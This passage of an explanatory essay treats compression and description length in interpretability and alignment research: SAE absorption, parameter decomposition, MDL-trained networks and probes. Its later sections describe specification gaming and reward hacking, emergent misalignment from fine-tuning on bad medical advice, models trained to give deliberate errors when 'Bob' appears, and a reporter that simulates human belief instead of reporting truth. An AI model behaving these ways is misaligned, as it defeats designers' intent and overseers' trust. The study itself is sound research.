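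This is a success for description length, although the only test of the strokes was how they looked. Brevity also explains only part of the success, because Ayonrinde and colleagues require latents to be "independently additive", so that people can understand each one without knowing which others are active. This requirement excludes decoders that combine latents in more complicated ways, even ones that would compress better.

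Sparsity and description length can favour different dictionaries. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each feature, or it could add a third latent for inputs with both and use the first two only when one feature occurs alone. The third latent always lowers the average number of active latents, so sparsity favours it. But if A and B are independent, it raises the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per input. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, it lowers the number of bits from 0.938 to 0.685. Description length therefore favours a separate latent only for combinations that are common enough.

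### A latent that goes silent

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. They mostly used SAEs Google DeepMind had published for its small language model Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent.

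The model still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, because the direction of the "short" latent included a small part of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as closely aligned with that direction as the main latent, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less likely to name the right letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent, switching the latent off made no significant difference.

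Feature absorption happens because the training objective penalizes one active latent less than two. In the intended dictionary, the word "short" activates both a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent. In the absorbed dictionary, it activates only the "short" latent, which represents both the word and its first letter, and the "starts with S" latent activates for words that start with S other than "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

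Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty favours absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let p be the probability that both features are present, r the probability that only the more general one is, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The penalty is then proportional to

p(2 − δ) + r,

which falls steadily as δ rises. They confirmed this in a toy example with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair.

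Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones and others trained for the study on two more models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, and the rate varied widely from letter to letter. The study's measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts a case only if all the main latents for a letter are inactive and one other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer.

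Changing an SAE's size or sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. Chanin and colleagues suggest that dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy might do better. They also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples, and on average it identified first letters better than any SAE's latents did. The information was therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs had spread it across latents in a misleading way.

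This matters more for safety than for spelling. A designer might monitor a latent that seems to mean "the diamond is missing". If one type of theft is common enough in the training data to have its own latent, the general latent might not activate for those thefts.

### Dictionaries that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) present evidence that SAEs do not find a network's basic concepts. If they did, a larger dictionary should contain the same concepts as a smaller one, perhaps with some additions. By stitching SAEs together, the researchers show that the dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained "meta-SAEs" on the directions in one SAE's dictionary to find a smaller set of directions that could produce them. Latents from a larger SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

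Chanin and colleagues cite an example from earlier work with meta-SAEs, in which a latent for Einstein broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would explain "starts with E", because the Einstein latent has to encode the first letter whenever the first-letter latent is inactive.

Counting bits can determine whether Einstein should have his own dictionary entry, but the answer depends on the text. With the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier, replacing three active latents with one saves about 43 bits each time he comes up. But adding an entry slightly increases the number of bits needed to identify every other latent. Even ignoring the bits needed to store it, the new entry shortens the total only if Einstein comes up more than about once every 11,500 tokens. For the same network, the dictionary that gives the shortest total would probably include an entry for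 him if the text were a history of physics, but not if it were a cookbook.

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for basic units by other methods or choose a dictionary size that suits the task. In the second case, SAEs may still be useful, but the designer decides how finely to divide the concepts.

### Taking the weights apart

An SAE can keep adding latents because nothing requires them to correspond to separate parts of the network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead break up the network's weights. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for components with three properties:

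- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible.

For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Braun and colleagues would count those weights as one component. Removing that component should change the network's output on inputs that require the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

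They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix detects one pattern in its input and responds with one pattern in its output, and the rank of any matrix is the smallest number of these pieces that add up to it. If there are C components, describing the ones that the network uses on a given input takes

log₂ C + α × rank

bits for each, where α is the number of bits needed to state how strongly one rank-one piece is acting.

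The value of α affects which pieces count as a single mechanism. Suppose C is 1,024, so that naming a component takes 10 bits, and the network uses each of two rank-one pieces on 100 inputs. With α at 7, merging the pieces shortens the total description if the network uses both on at least 59 inputs. That threshold falls to 17 with α at 1 and rises to 96 with α at 100. If α were 0, the shortest description would merge everything into one component, the original network. Braun and colleagues treat α as a setting that controls how finely the method divides the network. The designer therefore has to choose a precision here too, as Alice did when stating the coin's bias.

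Like ARC's surprise accounting, this measure describes a particular network, so a simpler network can't replace the original. But components can add up to the right weights without showing how the network works. Someone could train 99 small networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks in its own way, and define a hundredth component as the original weights minus the sum of the other 99. All 100 components would add up to the original exactly, and one would be enough for each input, but the 99 might have nothing to do with how the original works.

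To exclude this, Braun and colleagues require the output to stay the same when any combination of the unused components is partly or completely removed. The 99 false components would fail this test, because leaving some of them in would disrupt the others.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

Training can't minimise this description length directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in whole steps. APD therefore uses three approximate losses. The first penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then trains the most influential ones to reproduce that output on their own. The third penalises a smooth substitute for rank. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also had to match activations inside the network, because the components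 could otherwise have produced the right outputs by a different computation.

"Interpretability in Parameter Space" tests attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) on small networks whose true mechanisms researchers had good reason to think they knew. One network stores more features than it has dimensions, another computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and a third spreads the same task over two layers.

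| Network | What APD recovered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | The right directions (average similarity 0.998 out of 1) | Components had 89% of the correct size; training was fragile |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | The right directions (0.996) | Components had 94% of the correct size |
| 100 functions, one layer | A component for each function | Some components also did part of a second function |
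| 100 functions, two layers | Components spanning both layers | More components represented two functions |

For the 100 functions in one layer, Braun and colleagues also switched off half the components at random. The output usually changed little if the relevant components stayed on, and changed a lot if they didn't. But the error was sometimes large even with the relevant components on, because a component that had been switched off was doing part of the computation.

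These results are better evidence than the MNIST strokes, because the researchers could compare the components with an answer they had worked out independently. But APD often needed extensive tuning to find that answer. In particular, the researchers had to choose how many components to keep active, a number nobody would know in advance for a realistic network. Each component also took as much memory as the whole network.

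*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses these problems by starting with rank-one pieces that each belong to a single layer. For every input, a small learned function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays unchanged and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.

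Training combines four losses. One requires the pieces to add up to the original weights. Another requires the randomly weakened network to give the original output, and a third applies the same test to one layer at a time. The fourth keeps the importances low, since otherwise the function could give every piece an importance of 1 and nothing would be weakened. Splitting an important piece in two doesn't lower this loss, because the network would then need both halves.

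Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the true mechanisms in all of the toy networks, including two that were too hard to decompose practically with APD. It also avoided the shrinkage. This supports the view that many of APD's errors came from its approximations. But the method doesn't determine which pieces belong to the same mechanism, the step that depended on α. The researchers could group the pieces in the toy networks because they already knew the true mechanisms.

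*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the approach to small Transformers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method called VPD that tests more strictly whether pieces are unimportant. VPD weakens those pieces at random and also searches for the combination that does the most damage, because random tests could easily miss a rare failure. If the output changed only when 20 particular unimportant pieces were all below half strength, for example, a random test would detect this about once in a million tries. The resulting components can be linked into diagrams that people can interpret, but unlike the toy networks, the language model has no known correct decomposition to compare them with.

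### Would an exact count prevent absorption?

These failures may occur because the methods only approximate description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that using description length instead of sparsity may avoid undesirable splitting, and Braun and colleagues attribute some of APD's errors to the rule for choosing active components. We can test this explanation on absorption by counting the bits exactly.

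In Chanin and colleagues' toy example, the general feature, which we call "starts with S", is present in 25% of inputs. The specific feature, "short", is present in 5%, always together with the general one. The possible codes for the set of active latents are as follows.

| Dictionary and code | Average active latents | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, each latent coded separately | 0.30 | 1.098 |
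| Absorbed, each latent coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| Intended, "short" sent only if "starts with S" is active | 0.30 | 0.992 |
| Absorbed, general latent sent only if "short" is inactive | 0.25 | 0.992 |

If Alice codes each latent separately, the absorbed dictionary is shorter, so replacing sparsity with description length doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code. For example, Alice first says whether an animal is present and, if one is, then says whether it is a bird. They show that this always takes fewer bits than separate codes for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". In the table, the hierarchical code makes the intended dictionary shorter than the absorbed one.

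But that comparison gives only the intended dictionary a code that uses the relationship between its latents. In the absorbed dictionary, the two latents are never active together, so Alice can skip the general latent whenever "short" is active. The two dictionaries then take the same number of bits. Each contains two directions, so the totals stay equal when the dictionary itself is counted at a fixed precision. A designer who allows hierarchies but not exclusions will get the intended dictionary because of the code she chose.

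Real features also vary in strength, which makes complete absorption harder because a single "short" latent can't adjust the strengths of its two parts separately. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary slightly, its latent sometimes activated weakly as a correction. In one example, both features had a strength of 1 but the general latent activated at only 0.22, so a designer looking for strong activations would still miss it.

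Breaking up the weights doesn't necessarily help. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length one, standing for "starts with S" and "short". Suppose a layer copies both directions and ignores everything else. We can write its weights in two ways:

W = s sᵀ + t tᵀ = s(s − t)ᵀ + (s + t)tᵀ.

Each term is a rank-one component, and both versions sum to the same weights. The activations for "short" are s + t. The first version needs both components to copy them, which takes 2(log₂ C + α) bits. In the second version, the first component outputs zero because the s and t parts cancel. The second component outputs s + t by itself, which takes log₂ C + α bits. For other words that start with S, each version uses one component.

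The absorbed version is therefore shorter under the ideal formula that Braun and colleagues set out to approximate, at least when the two features always have equal strengths. Merging both components into one of rank two would take log₂ C + 2α bits, which is still longer. The toy networks don't show whether trained decompositions absorb features in this way, because none of their features implies another. The stricter tests in later work wouldn't prevent absorption, since a component that outputs zero on "short" can be weakened by any amount without changing the result.

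## Experiments on which rule the shortest description selects

Absorption was easy to spot because anyone can tell which words start with S. Researchers also know the right answer when they train a network on a task whose rule they chose. Several rules may fit the training examples, but new examples on which those rules give different answers show which one the network learned.

### Networks that count

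In one such task, each string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as ab or aaabbb. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. If no training string has more than 22 a's, the network could store a table of lengths up to 22, keep a count that drifts slightly, or count exactly. All three would predict the training strings about equally well, but only exact counting works for a thousand a's.

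In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for the recurrent network (one that carries information from each symbol to the next) with the shortest two-part code. Their code lists the network's units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits. Gradient descent doesn't work on this objective because a tiny change to a weight can add many bits to its code. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of 125,000 networks and keeps the ones with shorter total code lengths.

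From 500 training strings, the search produced a network in which one unit's value goes up by one for every a and down by one for every b. The network predicts the end of the string when the numbers of a's and b's are equal. It is small enough that Lan and colleagues could prove it gives every symbol the right probability, to within one part in a million, for strings of any length.

Conventional training on the same strings never produced a perfect network in 84 configurations. The best one scored 99.8% on the symbols that the rule fully determines. A network that kept predicting b and never predicted the end would score about the same, because the test strings had about 520 a's on average.

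The search also found exact networks for several harder rules, including one in which the number of c's equals the number of a's plus the number of b's. The network for that rule has a single counter, which moves one way for every symbol that isn't a c and back for every c. It behaves exactly as intended, but it doesn't count a's and b's separately, so someone looking inside it for a variable that stands for the number of a's wouldn't find one.

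On strings of matched brackets, the network correctly gives zero probability to closing a bracket when none is open, and to ending the string while a bracket is still open. The true probability of opening another bracket is always 30%, but the network's estimate falls as the nesting gets deeper, to about 11% with ten brackets open. Strings that deep are so rare that the error adds very little to the encoded length of the data.

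### Small weights and simple weights

Most researchers who want a simpler network penalise the size of its weights. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. But a small number can take many bits to write down. In this code, which writes numbers as fractions, 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes about 57 bits, while the larger number 0.1 is 1/10 and takes about 13.

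In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, by hand so that it counts exactly. They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one handled strings of up to 72 a's, although its training strings had at most 21. At 73 it started accepting strings with one b too few, because its count lost a small amount at each step.

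The exact network prevents leaks by using weights above 100, which L1 and L2 penalise heavily. The next table gives the lowest value of each objective that the researchers found near each network.

| Objective | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a light L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a light L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 |
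| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Only description length favours the exact network. The researchers also moved its weights in two random directions, and the original network had the shortest description of those they tried. This second result is weaker evidence, because a random move turns simple fractions into complicated ones that take longer to describe. A network with simple weights and the wrong rule would probably pass the same test.

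In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They put an exact network into the starting population of a genetic algorithm and used the algorithm to search for a network that scored better under each objective. The table shows the percentage by which the final network's code length on test strings exceeded the best possible.

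| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The negative figure is possible because the test strings are a finite sample of the language. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the algorithm moved from the exact network to others that fitted the training strings better and the test strings worse. Gradient descent also moved away from exact weights on the three languages where Abudy and colleagues could use it, though the final networks were at most 5% above the best possible. They couldn't try description length with gradient descent, for the reason given earlier.

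### When the shorter network has the wrong rule

Abudy and colleagues conclude that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations. Two rows of the table don't quite fit that conclusion. To handle two kinds of bracket, as in [()], a network needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are open and in what order. The algorithm started with a network that has a stack and replaced it with a smaller network that predicts test strings 2% worse. In a separate run that could change only the weights, the algorithm shortened the exact network without making it less accurate, so we can compare the two networks' totals in bits.

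| Network for two kinds of bracket | Network | Training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, after shortening | 490 | 2,121.5 | 2,611.5 |
| Selected by description length | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 |

The search selected the wrong rule because the objective favoured it. The selected network is the shorter description by 154 bits, just as "a fair coin" was the shortest description of a slightly bent coin.

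More data should reverse the result. The exact network takes 163 more bits to describe and saves about 9 bits on these 500 strings, so its total should be shorter with roughly 19 times as many strings. The 2021 experiments are consistent with this estimate. With 20,000 strings, a hand-built stack network that implements the exact rule had a total of 147,804 bits, but the search missed it and found nothing shorter than 148,497 bits. Lan and colleagues suggest that half of a stack may be useless, which would leave the search algorithm no series of small improvements to follow.

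The toy English grammar produces sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The network selected for it takes 414 bits, less than half the length of the hand-built one, and fits the training sentences slightly better. But the selected network gives zero probability to some continuations that the grammar allows. A more compact network that matches the grammar exactly may exist, so this case could be a failure of the search, the objective or both.

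These failures are mild compared with the human simulator, because anyone can generate longer or rarer strings that would expose them. Finding the shortest network remains the larger practical problem. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training failed to find a hand-built solution several thousand times shorter than the one it reached. They looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. A short solution needs weights that cluster tightly around a few values, so that naming a cluster almost specifies the weight, but training tended to merge the clusters into one broad cluster.

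### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unexplained change, and the solver must work out what the same change would do to a new grid. Many rules fit two or three examples, but the puzzle's designer intended a particular one.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, solve ARC-AGI puzzles with a system called CompressARC, which starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. A decoder with 76,000 weights turns a latent code into all the grids, including the missing one. Training minimises the bits in the latent code plus the bits needed to correct the known grids, the same sum that a variational autoencoder minimises. The objective has no term for the missing grid, so the system's answer is whatever the decoder produces for it.

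With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the generalisation of such a compact network remarkable, and the work won third place among the year's papers.

A score of 20% is low for the benchmark. A brute-force search through possible rules had already reached 40% on a private set of puzzles without any training. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 lists a score of 97.5%. Both models had learned from vast amounts of other data, so comparing their scores with the 20% shows how much prior knowledge helps, not whether compression picks sensible rules.

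Better evidence about which rule the shortest description selects comes from examining the system's latent representation of a puzzle it solved. The puzzle's grid is divided into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. By the end of training, only four of the latent's 18 parts still held any information. Two of them recorded where the dividing lines were, and another matched colours with directions. A person would use these same variables to explain the puzzle. In some repeats, one of the four parts also lost its information, and the system then usually got the answer wrong.

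CompressARC can't count, rotate or reflect shapes, move them far, tell whether a shape is connected, or repeat a step many times. On a puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, it extends the pattern a short way and then guesses. Liao and Gu think its abilities come from particular layers, which they designed with the training puzzles in mind. For instance, one operation shifts a grid by one pixel, so short moves are easy to describe. The network has no short way to express a rotation, even though people can describe one in a word. The layers are therefore the programming language in which the system measures simplicity, and much of its success comes from how well that language suits the puzzles.

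The sum that training minimises also leaves out the decoder's weights. Even at one bit each, they would take 76,000 bits, while eight 10-by-10 grids in ten colours take only about 2,700 bits to write out in full. The system therefore doesn't strictly find a short program for each puzzle. Something other than the counted bits, probably the architecture and the way gradient descent works, must keep the decoder from memorising the grids.

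### When more data helps and when it harms

Ordinary training doesn't count the bits in a network's weights at all, but it may still behave as if it did. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, test this by treating a network as a learner that picks the shortest two-part code. For N training examples, it should choose the rule p with the lowest value of

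L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label, compared with the best possible predictions. A complex rule then beats a simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

The top of the fraction is the extra length of the complex rule, and the bottom is what it saves on each label.

The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is 5 or more. In the first set-up, the shape of the digit always gives the right label. The digit's colour also matches the label in 75% of the images, but only because most images come from one of two sources. A network that relies on colour will fail if the mix of sources changes.

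Encoding a label takes 0.81 bits if only the colour is known, and none if the digit can be read. Suppose that the colour rule is 50 bits long and the digit rule 2,000 (both lengths are invented). The digit rule then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 1,950/0.81, or about 2,400, images. More data helps here because the colour shortcut needs extra bits for every label. If colour matched the label 90% of the time, reading the digit would save only 0.47 bits per label, and the switch would come at about 4,200 images.

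In the researchers' second set-up, more data makes the result worse. They flip 15% of the labels, so even someone who reads every digit perfectly needs 0.61 bits per label. The two sources are equally common, so colour alone is useless for predicting the label. Each image also has a watermark in its last column of pixels, taken from one set of 50 patterns for the first source and a different 50 for the second. Someone who has memorised all 100 patterns can identify the source, and the source and colour together give the label exactly.

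If the digit rule again takes 2,000 bits and the watermark rule takes 8,000, the watermark rule gives the shorter total description above 6,000/0.61, or about 9,800, images. It predicts the training data perfectly but is useless on images from a new source. Below that threshold the network uses the digits, as the designer wants, so she can avoid the watermark rule by limiting the amount of data. If 5% of the labels were flipped instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to about 21,000 images.

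To measure description lengths instead of inventing them, Marty and colleagues scrambled every feature except one and added up the excess loss from poor early predictions, a quantity much like the regret of a prequential code. They then trained ordinary networks on the unscrambled data and looked for the point where scrambling the complex feature began to hurt accuracy more than scrambling the simple one. Across all variations of the task, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

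That is a strong result for a theory of ordinary training, although the images were artificial and the networks had only two hidden layers. It is also slightly circular, because the "length" of a rule measures how many examples this kind of network needs to learn it, so we should expect networks to use quickly learned rules when data are scarce. The theory's main achievement is predicting when networks switch from a quickly learned rule to a more accurate one.

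The vault is harder than either set-up. Its two reporters agree on every training question, so the bottom of the fraction is zero.

### A broad rule that costs less than a narrow one

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules because the network has already learned part of them. A language model has learned many concepts, and some of these may be broader than a designer wants.

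In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on bad medical advice, and the models went on to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. "Give bad medical advice" would have fitted the data, but the models had learned something closer to "be harmful". The researchers could produce the narrow behaviour by penalising changes to the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favoured the broad behaviour. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and adding noise to that change did less damage.

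Tolerance to noise is closer to description length than the size of the weights is, because a variational code needs fewer bits for weights that don't have to be exact. Neither measure is itself a code length. Weight size can be misleading, since among the counting networks the exact counter had by far the larger weights.

This is closer to the imagined cases than the counting networks are. Examples of medical advice can't determine how a model should answer questions about anything else, so more of the same data wouldn't select the narrow rule. But people can easily see the broad rule's harmful answers and add examples to correct them, whereas in the imagined cases a reporter's wrong answers look right to the people checking them.

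### Probes on models trained to make mistakes

To test a reporter directly, researchers need a model that represents the truth but sometimes gives a different answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) made such models by fine-tuning them to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise.

Their reporter is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it only on prompts without Bob, where the true answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that follows either one will be right every time. On prompts with Bob, the two answers differ. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on recurrent networks, reports that in the original experiment the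 probe could still recover the right answer when Bob's name was in the prompt.

A probe that tracks the truth has as many weights as one that tracks the model's upcoming answer, so at a fixed precision their descriptions are equally long, and length doesn't explain why the probe tracked the truth. What the probe tracks may depend on how strongly the model represents each. Suppose one direction in the activations carries the truth with strength 3, and a perpendicular one carries the upcoming answer with strength 2. The probe with the smallest weights that fits the training prompts uses both directions, with weights proportional to their strengths. When the two disagree, the truth contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and the upcoming answer 2 × 2 = 4, so the probe's output matches the truth. If we swap the strengths, the same training produces a probe that reproduces Bob's errors.

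As in the vault example, the reporter trains only on cases where two rules agree. Here the rival rule is to report the model's coming answer, which is much simpler than simulating a human because the probe can read that answer directly from the activations. A linear probe can't simulate a person itself. It could imitate the human simulator only if the predictor already represented what people would believe, in a form that a weighted sum can read.

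A linear probe may be too simple to be a direct translator, but a reporter large enough to translate might also be large enough to simulate a person.

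## How these failures compare with reward hacking and specification gaming

Researchers who train agents with rewards have long had a similar problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward, because the learning algorithm did what it was supposed to do. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained or scored with a reward.

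By this definition, the human simulator is an example of specification gaming. It is a short reporter that answers every training question correctly, which is what the designers asked for. The code (D xor L, L) is another example, because no code for the vault is shorter, but its first bit doesn't mean "diamond". More exact definitions treat these two cases differently.

### Whether switching pays

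Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true reward across a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They call the two rewards hackable if the set contains policies a and b such that

proxy(a) < proxy(b) and true(a) > true(b).

A proxy can be hacked if some change in behavior raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic gains the robot a point but loses the owner a point. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

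We can apply the definition of hackability to descriptions by treating encodings as the options. The proxy reward is minus the number of bits, and the true reward is 1 if the variables mean what the designer thinks and 0 if they don't. In Christiano's illustration, switching from the direct translator to the human simulator saves 9,000 bits and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, so the two rewards are hackable. Switching from (D, L) to (D xor L, L) also lowers the true reward to 0 but saves no bits, so the rewards are unhackable if those two codes are the only options.

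This isn't very reassuring, because "unhackable" means that no improvement in the proxy lowers the true reward, and here the proxy can't be improved. Skalse and colleagues point out that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward for the same reason.

The result also depends on which codes are available. Suppose we add a three-bit code, (D, L, D), that repeats the diamond bit as a check. Switching from this code to (D xor L, L) saves a bit but loses the meaning, so the rewards are now hackable. Switching to (D, L) would have saved the same bit and kept the meaning, but the designer's objective scores the two shorter codes equally.

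Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act randomly, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. The robot's two-room proxy meets neither condition. Suppose one policy cleans all three rooms with a 45% chance and otherwise does nothing. It averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.35 on the owner's true reward. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both, so switching to it raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

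If the set of policies is finite, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable but doesn't exactly match the true reward. A designer who has to pick one encoding from a list is in this more favourable position. Skalse and colleagues also accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts harmful switches between policies that training is unlikely to make, so a hackable proxy can still work well.

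### Proxies that look good before anyone optimises them

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think a definition of reward hacking should distinguish a reasonable proxy from a reward that was never any good. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward would produce terrible results, but few people would call it reward hacking. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward under that policy, as average speed is with short commutes. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

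Description length can meet both conditions. Suppose a designer would normally get her reporters from the following mix. (The shares, and the length of the memorised list, are invented.)

| Reporter | Share | Bits | Truthful when the camera is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised list of answers | 60% | 1,000,000 | No |
| Direct translator | 30% | 10,000 | Yes |
| Human simulator | 10% | 1,000 | No |

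Across this mix, brevity and truthfulness have a correlation of about 0.8, because most of the bad reporters are very long. But the shortest reporter is the human simulator, which is never truthful in these cases, while a reporter drawn at random from the mix is truthful 30% of the time. Selecting for brevity is therefore reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Choosing between two codes of equal length doesn't count, because a length that never varies can't correlate with truthfulness.

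Their remedy is to penalise policies that stray too far from the base policy, which they prove guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. They tested it in simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood-sugar control, and in training language models from human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition, which is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its corrected rewards aren't hackable in this sense. Such a penalty would stop our designer from always choosing the human simulator, but she couldn't use it to identify which reporters in her original mix were truthful.

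### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources.

Their example is a system that ranks online content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the amounts start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise as high as 20, when all four are at 5. If the system goes on to maximize the proxy, revenue and engagement reach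 7.07 each, variety and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. They also prove that the person's utility falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact. Compact roughly means that the set includes its edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction.

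If readable variables take extra bits, readability is one of these omitted attributes. An objective that counts only bits will reduce it, much as powerful decoders left their latents empty because using them took slightly more bits. But the theorem assumes that every attribute uses up resources, and readability doesn't when a readable code is as short as an unreadable one. In that case, the objective creates no pressure against readability.

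In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical critique, Neth accepts the model but not the compactness condition. He imagines that we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, where neither can be negative and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. We can't measure beauty, so we maximise happiness, which takes us to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If we started at 3 and 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If we started at 2 and 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty can't fall below zero. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't tell us whether maximising the proxy will leave us worse off. NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) contain a similar reading of the theorem, that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

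Neth also thinks the condition excludes too much. It can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, yet maximising a proxy can obviously do harm even then.

He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present. The condition holds when we start at 3 and 3, but not when we start at 2 and 2. When it holds, maximising the proxy will eventually leave us worse off than doing nothing. A designer could apply the same test to her reporter. If she already has a readable one, and would rather keep it than have an unreadable one, however short, she shouldn't shorten it without limit.

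### The $5,000 random file

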